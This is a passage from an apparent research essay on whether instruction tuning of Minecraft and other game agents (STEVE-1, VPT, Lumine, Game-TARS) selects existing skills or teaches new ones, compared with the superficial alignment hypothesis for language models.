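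With more data, the agent also stopped punching the air when asked to punch a tree and walked to one first. VPT already walked to trees without being asked, so the agent had probably learned when to do so. After 60 million frames, an agent given only the goal of building a tower sometimes collected logs and then built a small one. VPT could already do both steps, but nobody had told the agent to do them in that order. This could be a small case of acquisition, though Lifshitz and colleagues don't report how often it happened.

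### What contractor play could have taught

STEVE-1's tuning data include demonstrations of many skills well beyond its evaluation tasks. About 180 hours of the data show contractors building houses from scratch. VPT learned to make stone tools from recordings of the same kind of house building, so these could plausibly have taught STEVE-1 to make tools too.

The 210 hours generated by VPT agents are another possible source of skills. Some of those agents had learned toolmaking through reinforcement learning. A policy trained to imitate the agents could pick up their skills even if the model it started from lacked them.

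GROOT shows that contractor play can teach a wide range of behavior to an agent with no pretrained policy, so VPT's pretraining is not necessary for following instructions in Minecraft. STEVE-1 may have learned its skills differently, because training is less likely to build a skill from scratch in a network that already has it. But given GROOT's result, a skill in STEVE-1 is poor evidence that the skill came from VPT, unless VPT also shows it.

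STEVE-1's limited crafting suggests that it did not learn everything in the recordings. After tuning on house building, VPT made wooden and stone tools from a fresh start, whereas STEVE-1 can craft a wooden pickaxe when it has the materials and is already looking at a table. The difference may come from STEVE-1's short-range training goals, which gave it little practice in choosing a whole sequence of steps.

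### Trees, villagers and houses

If tuning mainly selects existing behavior, the base policy should already contain internal signals that tuning can use, and its mistakes should often persist after tuning. Jucys and colleagues examined the internals of the diamond-trained VPT model, which had never received instructions, and found some evidence of both.

Researchers recorded the activity of one early layer when the agent faced a tree and when it stood in an empty field. They subtracted the empty-field activity from the tree activity, multiplied the difference by three, and added it to the same layer during play. The agent then kept punching even when there was nothing to hit. When they subtracted the scaled difference instead, the agent did not punch a tree directly in front of it.

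STEVE-1 similarly uses a goal to shift the network's internal features. The experiment left the weights unchanged, so its shift must have used a connection between trees and attacking that VPT already had. But the agent could also no longer complete other tasks. A crude shift can turn a behavior on or off, whereas STEVE-1 can approach a tree, chop it and stop when the goal changes. Instruction tuning had to learn better shifts, change the rest of the network, or both.

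Jucys and colleagues then tested what VPT treats as a tree. They replaced a trunk with a villager in brown clothes, kept him in place with invisible blocks, and put leaves above him. In about 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches. Images of the network's internal activity showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. VPT apparently treats anything brown and upright under green leaves as a tree.

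STEVE-1 makes a similar mistake. When Jucys and colleagues put it in a village and told it to chop trees, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. The mistake may come from VPT, since Lifshitz and colleagues warn that biases from pretraining can remain after tuning. But it could also come, wholly or partly, from the goal, which MineCLIP supplied, because MineCLIP's vectors also place similar scenes close together. Testing untuned VPT in the same village would help to separate these causes.

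The network's memory also helps explain how it carries out a long routine. VPT's memory holds only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, yet making a diamond pickaxe takes it three to ten minutes. Its attention mechanism, which determines which earlier frames influence the current action, focuses on the last three or four frames and a few older ones. Some of the older frames show a block breaking or a message that the player has made a new tool. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent uses these frames to determine which stage of the task it has reached. When they erased the memory at every step, the agent struggled to chop a single log and never crafted anything.

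A network with this kind of memory could complete a long task by recognizing each stage, without storing a plan. That would fit STEVE-1's success with chained goals, where a person supplies the next stage. This explanation is tentative because attention shows where the network gets information but not how it uses it.

Jucys and colleagues also set each of 8,192 outputs in the attention layers to zero in turn, for every frame of a 15-second recording, to see which ones controlled the agent. Removing a single output made a meaningful difference only when VPT was uncertain, and not when its probability of attacking was close to 0 or 100 percent. Small changes during tuning may likewise matter most when the agent is choosing what to do, such as whether to approach a tree, and have little effect once it is chopping. This would favor selection, but the experiment did not test instruction tuning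 directly.

All of these results come from one set of trained weights. Jucys and colleagues compare this to a biology laboratory having only one rat. Another training run could produce a network that plays equally well but represents trees differently.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The simplest missing experiment is to run the base policy that STEVE-1 was tuned from many times, giving it the materials it needs at the start. To test whether it can make a wooden pickaxe, the agent would start with planks and sticks, facing a crafting table. If it made no pickaxe in 10,000 attempts, its true success rate would probably be below about one in 3,300.

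Results from only a few attempts can be misleading. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode, and it dropped them from its inventory and went looking for trees. They then needed more than 500 episodes to see this again, and in most of the others the agent used the logs and continued with its task. From the first episode alone, one might have concluded that VPT couldn't use materials it had not collected itself. A full episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 10,000 episodes would take around 2,500 processor-hours, though short crafting tests would need much less.

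Researchers could also record STEVE-1 completing a task and calculate how likely the base policy was to take the same actions. Let $P$ be the fraction of the base policy's attempts that succeed. If tuning did nothing except pick out those successes, each successful trajectory $\tau$ would become $1/P$ times as likely:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\tau)} = \log \frac{1}{P}.$$

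This assumes that selection doesn't affect chance events in the game. With a base success rate of 1 percent, the difference should be about 4.6 for the whole trajectory, however long it is. A much larger difference would mean that STEVE-1 succeeds in a way the base policy rarely would.

It would also help to see where the two policies differ. If the base policy gives a 5 percent probability to turning toward a tree but then matches STEVE-1's probabilities for every attack, tuning has mainly redirected it. If it gives each of 30 cursor movements in a crafting menu a tenth of the probability that STEVE-1 does, the difference reaches 69, and tuning has probably taught it how to use the menu. The test should run without guidance, which would exaggerate the differences. It should also allow for harmless changes in style, because a difference of only 0.02 per step adds up to 60 over 3,000 steps.

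Researchers could also remove one skill from the tuning data. The contractor recordings log crafted items, so researchers could delete every segment in which someone uses a crafting table and retrain STEVE-1. They would also have to remove such segments from the VPT-generated play. Lifshitz and colleagues' test without the words "dirt" and "dig" left the policy's training recordings intact, so it did not address whether tuning selects skills or teaches them. Retraining would cost about $60 per run at the original price.

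If the new agent could still craft a pickaxe on request, the skill would almost certainly have come from its starting weights. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent would also have had no chance to learn which goals refer to crafting. Searching for a better goal vector, as Zhao and colleagues did, might reveal a skill that ordinary prompts could not elicit. The base policy's success rate would be another check.

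Finally, researchers could train only STEVE-1's goal layer while VPT stays frozen. They should test both the foundation model and the reinforcement-learning model, to separate skills learned from video from those learned through practice. If the frozen agent failed at a task, VPT might lack the skill, or a single shift of its features might be too crude to activate it. Letting more of the network change in later runs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

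## How far the comparison with language models holds

Language-model researchers have run tests much like those still missing for STEVE-1. They have measured how accuracy changes with the amount of tuning, retrained one layer of a network while freezing the rest, and estimated how much information a model needs to perform a new task. Their results support the superficial alignment hypothesis better for style and safety than for reasoning, and playing Minecraft is in some ways more like reasoning than like either of the other two.

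### The ratings behind LIMA

The original evidence came from LIMA, a language model tuned on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. The ratings were fairly consistent, with two workers agreeing about 82 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, and judged that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

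Of these 50 prompts, 43 had a training example in a related format. LIMA therefore added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. Its model failed on four of these 20 prompts and gave excellent answers to nine. A model that had only memorized a few answer formats should have done much worse, though 20 prompts allow only a rough comparison.

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied the tuning data for a smaller LLaMa model and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 forum answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. More varied prompts also helped, but adding more examples of the same kind did little. This supports the claim that a small tuning set is enough, at least when answers are judged by how helpful people or ChatGPT find them.

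### Reasoning improves after style has settled

Raghavendra and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, including math, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. They tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to about 10,000. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

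The constant $b$ is fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would give about 1.6 times the accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so this growth has to stop eventually, but it continued well beyond LIMA's 1,000 examples.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. On math and multi-step questions, the models learned the expected format after about 100 examples, but mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept declining with more data.

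They also tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 math problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7 percent right and the math-tuned copy got 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4 percent of the time and the math-tuned copy less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-4o evidently gave more weight to style than to correctness. This is a reason to doubt LIMA's ratings too, although many of LIMA's test prompts had no single right answer.

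Rising accuracy does not prove that tuning taught the models to reason, however, because tuning may have made an existing ability more reliable. This might also explain another of the researchers' results. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. The base model answered 8 percent of the direct questions correctly, while a copy tuned on multi-step reasoning answered 32 percent, even though its tuning data contained no newer facts. The tuned copy was probably better at using what it already knew to make educated guesses.

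### What a new output layer can change

The last layer of a language model converts internal features into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only this layer of the base model LLaMA2 to imitate the scores of LLaMA2-chat, the version tuned as an assistant. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the model still related the words of a text to one another exactly as before. Chen, Perin and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever this procedure can transfer.

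The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Measure | Base model | New output layer only | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average across this model and a larger one, the new output layer recovered 58 percent of the improvement in math and 78 percent in truthfulness. It recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity.

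In one of their examples, the model has to find the total cost of several boxes of pastries. The base model adds up the wrong numbers. With the new output layer, it works through the problem step by step and gets all three subtotals right, but then adds $204, $160 and $330 and gets $894 instead of $694. The fully tuned model gets the sum right.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions token by token. The base and tuned models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. The new output layer removed nearly all of that difference but was less successful later in the answer. Tuning therefore seems to both change how an answer begins and improve the steps that follow. The Minecraft equivalents would be turning toward a tree and moving the cursor correctly through a crafting menu.

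Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to defining "superficial" by what a single output layer can extract, because a model may store knowledge in a form that such a layer can't reach. Goal tuning in Minecraft supports this objection, because it improves multi-step behavior while leaving the policy unchanged. A skill could therefore be present in the network even if a new output layer fails to bring it out.

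### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on which part of the network changes. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target using the model:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

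The program can contain a prompt, changes to the weights, or compressed training examples with instructions to train on them. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, which give an upper limit on its length. They tried prompts, small add-on networks and subsets of training data on three language models. They compressed text with the model itself, since a model that predicts a text well needs few bits to store it.

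On GSM8K, the untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. The shorter program therefore brought most of the improvement, and the next 6 points took a program more than 250 times as long. These results give some support to both sides of the earlier dispute, because very little information is enough for a strong score, but performance doesn't level off as early as critics thought the hypothesis predicted.

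The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which don't change the weights, so the large improvement is good evidence of selection. At least for large recent models, GSM8K is therefore a less convincing example of a skill that tuning has to teach than the studies of output layers and tuning examples suggest.

Some models needed much longer programs. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program about 6 gigabytes long. After its developers post-trained it, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Part of this change may come from practice with the test's format, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

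### A goal vector as a two-kilobyte program

The same measure gives strikingly small numbers for Minecraft. GROOT's network represents each video frame with 1,024 numbers. A goal vector of that size, stored at 16 bits per number, takes

$$1{,}024 \times 16 = 16{,}384 \text{ bits},$$

or about 2 kilobytes. The vectors that Zhao and colleagues tuned had 512 numbers, so each would take 1 kilobyte. One of them tripled GROOT's success at making a crafting table in unfamiliar scenes. At this size, adapting a Minecraft agent looks about as cheap as adapting a language model to solve math problems.

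But this comparison leaves out most of the work, which is training the policy to use a goal vector. VPT had no goal input, so the same 2 kilobytes would have no effect on it. The vector's size measures how much information it takes to redirect GROOT or STEVE-1 after that training. The vector's closest counterpart in language is the short program for a model that has already been post-trained.

If the count starts from VPT, the program has to include everything needed to turn VPT into STEVE-1. Storing all 248 million tuned weights at 16 bits each would take about 500 megabytes, though a more compact encoding might be far smaller. For example, if VPT's frame features had 2,048 numbers, the layer that adds the goal would have about a million weights and take roughly 2 megabytes. Storing only that layer would be enough if training it alone worked, which nobody has shown. To follow typed instructions,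 the program would also need the prior and MineCLIP.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure also omits the work of finding a program, although it counts the finished prompt or weights. For a tuned goal vector, that work includes recording 360 attempts at each task and ranking them.

In Minecraft, a short program can also teach an agent new skills. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of program length excludes standard software libraries and doesn't limit running time. If the game engine also counts as a library, a few kilobytes of code could train VPT by reinforcement learning to craft a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues did essentially this over 1.3 million episodes. Dreamer found diamonds without a pretrained policy, so a short program might be enough even without VPT. Program length measures how much information someone has to supply, which can be small even when the agent learns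 a great deal from practice.

### Likenesses and differences

The most obvious similarity is that tuning takes far less compute and data than pretraining. STEVE-1's tuning took about 1 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and LIMA's 750,000 tuning tokens were a tiny amount compared with the text a language model is pretrained on. The base models could also already do much of what the tuned models do. VPT chops trees without instructions, and an untuned language model can solve many math problems with the right prompt.

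An important difference is that web text includes questions followed by answers and requests followed by results, so a language model learns how instructions relate to responses before tuning. Some of LIMA's tuning examples came from such pages. VPT learned only from frames and actions. The nearest thing to prompting it would be to fill its 6.4-second memory with frames of someone digging and hope that it continues. STEVE-1's tuning therefore had to create the connection between instructions and behavior, which language models already have from pretraining.

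Creating this connection took much more data than LIMA used. STEVE-1 trained on 54 million frames with recorded actions, about 72 times the number of tokens in LIMA's examples. The units aren't equivalent, since a word usually conveys more than a frame, which covers a twentieth of a second of play.

Another difference is that LIMA's examples all demonstrate one style, that of a helpful assistant, while STEVE-1 has to learn different behavior for different goals. The assistant style suits almost every prompt, so a tuned language model can make much the same adjustment everywhere and take the subject from the prompt. STEVE-1 has to dig for one goal and swim for another while looking at the same pond, so tuning has to teach it how hundreds of numbers in the goal input correspond to different activities. Under the hypothesis, tuning selects a "subdistribution of formats", but a goal is not a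 format in any ordinary sense.

Play is also much more repetitive than text. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent that ByteDance trained on hundreds of games, reports that more than 90 percent of the actions in its recordings are the same as the action before. A policy can therefore predict most actions correctly by repeating the previous one, whereas a language model that repeated the previous word would nearly always be wrong.

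ByteDance's researchers tested how much this matters by giving repeated actions less weight in the training loss. Without the reweighting, the agent predicted 59 percent of all actions correctly but only 12 percent of those that differed from the previous action. With it, overall accuracy fell to 47 percent, but accuracy on actions that differed from the previous one rose to 39 percent. The agent trained with reweighting also succeeded more often in the game, especially in combat. An instruction usually matters most when the agent should stop one activity and start another, and ordinary cloning gives a policy little practice at switching.

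Small errors also have more time to accumulate in Minecraft than in a typical text answer. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It would finish a 500-token answer without a fatal mistake about 61 percent of the time, but would get through one of STEVE-1's 3,000-step episodes only about 5 percent of the time. Most mistakes in Minecraft are not fatal, because an agent that misses a tree can turn around. Still, a wrong turn can lead to a view that no demonstrator faced, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake.

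The pastry problem shows that this difference is one of degree. One wrong digit spoils an otherwise good solution, much as one misplaced item spoils a crafting recipe. Minecraft may therefore be more like the math tests, where performance keeps improving with more data, than like the conversations on which people judged LIMA. A thousand examples might teach an agent what a user wants but not make it reliable enough to do it.

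### Game agents that already know language

Game agents built on vision-language models fall between these two cases. They start from a network trained on text and images from the web, so they can read an instruction before they have played a game. Their developers still have to teach them to play and to connect instructions with actions.

*Lumine* (2025) describes one of these agents, which ByteDance trained to play Genshin Impact, an open-world fantasy role-playing game. The agent uses the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL, which outputs mouse movements and keypresses as short strings of text. Training began with 1,731 hours of human play, mostly without instructions, mixed with some general web text and images.

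The next stage used 200 hours of play with instructions. Annotators first labeled 165 hours by sorting the activity in short clips into 38 categories. A classifier trained on those labels then sorted the remaining recordings. Wherever the category changed, for example from fighting to collecting, the software cut out a four-second clip, and GPT-4.1 wrote instructions for it. The researchers chose these moments because the base model already interacted well with nearby objects, characters and enemies, but struggled when a task required it to stop what it was doing and, for example, walk away to a specific place.

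Instruction tuning raised the agent's success on simple tasks by 61 percent in relative terms, to more than 80 percent in each of the four categories, so the base model must have succeeded about half the time. Combat improved most, with success doubling. After a fight, the tuned agent looked around for the treasure chest it had unlocked, while the base model tended to walk on. Each task ran only five times, but the benchmark has 141 tasks.

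Lumine provides better evidence than STEVE-1 that instruction tuning selects skills already learned in pretraining, because ByteDance cut the instruction data from its pretraining recordings. STEVE-1's tuning introduced contractor play that VPT had never trained on, so a new skill could have come from the new demonstrations. Lumine's tuning mainly added labels and further passes over familiar play. Those extra passes could still have improved some skills, and the pretraining data already included a small amount of instruction data, so the effects of pretraining and tuning can't be fully separated.

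*Lumine* also describes a version trained only on the instruction data, without the 1,731 hours of play. It did worse overall, particularly on hard tasks, which matches the experiment in which STEVE-1's tuning failed to teach a randomly initialized network to chop trees. However, it was slightly better at approaching and talking to characters. People often run past characters in ordinary play, and the pretrained version had apparently picked up that habit, so pretraining can teach behavior that tuning then has to suppress.

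Lumine could do more, without further training, when its instructions were more detailed. When told to collect an object floating in the air, it succeeded in 20 percent of attempts, but it succeeded every time when the instruction said to first climb the pillar on its right. Longer prompts also improved STEVE-1's performance, but they only added more phrases for the same activity, whereas Lumine could use an explanation of how to solve the problem. Lumine probably owes much of that ability to the language model it started from.

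A final stage used just 15 hours of play in which annotators wrote down the reasoning behind the player's decisions. On the five parts of a long story mission, the agent's successes rose from 10 of 15 attempts to 14. The earlier version often lost track of the mission when it met a puzzle or an enemy. The reasoning data included this mission, but the agent also did comparably well on later missions that appeared only in its pretraining play. The 15 hours can't have taught it those later missions, so this is a good example of a small dataset making existing skills more useful.

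Game-TARS needed more correction after pretraining. The agent would press the space bar to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to another key, and it kept pressing W, the usual key for walking forward, when the situation called for something else. To break these habits, the researchers randomly reassigned keys in the tuning data and explained the new assignments in the prompt. The agent then had to read the prompt to predict the right key instead of relying on what it had learned in pretraining.

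The table compares the amounts of play. It leaves out text and images from other sources.

| Agent | Play in pretraining | Play in instruction tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | About 70,000 hours | About 750 hours | 1% |
| Lumine | 1,731 hours | 200 hours | 12% |
| Game-TARS | About 20,000 hours | About 2,000 hours | 10% |

The two agents that had already learned language did not need a smaller share of instruction data than STEVE-1. However, they were meant to do much more, and VPT's pretraining set was unusually large. Computing time follows a similar pattern. The main version of Lumine took 19,008 GPU-hours to pretrain, and instruction tuning added 1,664, or about 9 percent.

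Game-TARS also shows how much broad pretraining can contribute. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised its success in Minecraft from 42 to 65 percent, and adding general images, text and non-game tasks raised it to 72 percent. However, it is a poor test of whether tuning selects existing skills or teaches new ones, because its developers mixed players' spoken reasoning into pretraining, which left no purely imitative base model to compare with the tuned one. They had tried separate stages for actions and reasoning, but the final agent performed worse.

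*HiSTEVE 1.0* describes a Minecraft agent that starts from a similar vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measures what each stage of training adds. The first column gives success on short tasks such as mining and crafting, and the second gives success on long tasks without the full planning system:

| Training | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 50.4% | 7.1% |
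| Minecraft knowledge, then imitation | 65.1% | 14.3% |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 80.7% | 14.3% |

Teaching the model about Minecraft before it imitated players improved its play considerably, so general knowledge of language and images was evidently not enough. Reinforcement learning then added another 16 points on short tasks. It could have made existing actions more reliable or taught the agent to recover from mistakes. *HiSTEVE 1.0* lists recovery as one purpose of the reinforcement learning.

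Better performance on short tasks did not automatically carry over to long ones. If five independent steps each succeed 65 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 12 percent of the time. At 81 percent per step, it would succeed 35 percent of the time. Yet the agent's success on long tasks stayed at 14.3 percent after reinforcement learning. Adding a system that tracks progress, checks whether each step is complete and chooses the next one raised success to 25.0 percent without changing the policy, so the policy could already do more than it achieved when its steps were poorly coordinated. With a fixed time limit for each step instead of that system, success was 10.7 percent.

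### Confirmation, or only a similar budget

A supporter of the hypothesis can make a good case from these agents. Lifshitz and colleagues applied an idea about text to a network that had never processed a word, and the network began to follow instructions. The same tuning could not teach a randomly initialized network to collect wood. Better goal vectors, more detailed instructions and better planning all improve agents whose weights stay fixed, so these networks contain abilities that their usual prompts do not bring out. Lumine improved a great deal when it was trained on labels for play that it had largely trained on already. On this reading, large imitative models in general learn many behaviors in pretraining, and a small amount of tuning makes those behaviors available on request, though researchers first noticed this in language.

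A skeptic would reply that tuning would also cost little if it taught new skills efficiently. Any good pretrained network learns faster than a randomly initialized one, and VPT began making tools after a similarly small amount of tuning on house building. STEVE-1 also needed MineCLIP and 540 hours of human play, and GROOT learned to follow video instructions without a pretrained policy.

The skeptic can also point out that STEVE-1 gained little on broad tests. In *HiSTEVE 1.0*'s comparison on the OpenHA benchmark, STEVE-1 succeeded on an average of 4.4 percent of tasks, while VPT without instructions succeeded on 4.8 percent. If VPT had many hidden skills, this tuning method brought out few of them.

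The supporter's case is stronger for Lumine than for STEVE-1. Lumine could already process text and was trained on familiar gameplay, whereas STEVE-1 learned to interpret goals and was trained on new demonstrations in the same run. The skeptic's last point is weaker than it looks, because a policy with many skills would still score badly if it misinterpreted most requests.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on VPT as on Lumine by tuning it only on goal-labeled clips from its own pretraining footage. Hindsight relabeling would supply the goals, and the inverse dynamics model has already estimated the actions. If the resulting agent followed instructions about as well as STEVE-1, the contractor recordings would not have been essential to STEVE-1's skills. If it could chop trees on request but no longer make a pickaxe, STEVE-1 probably learned toolmaking from those recordings, unless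 the base policy had already learned it through reinforcement learning.
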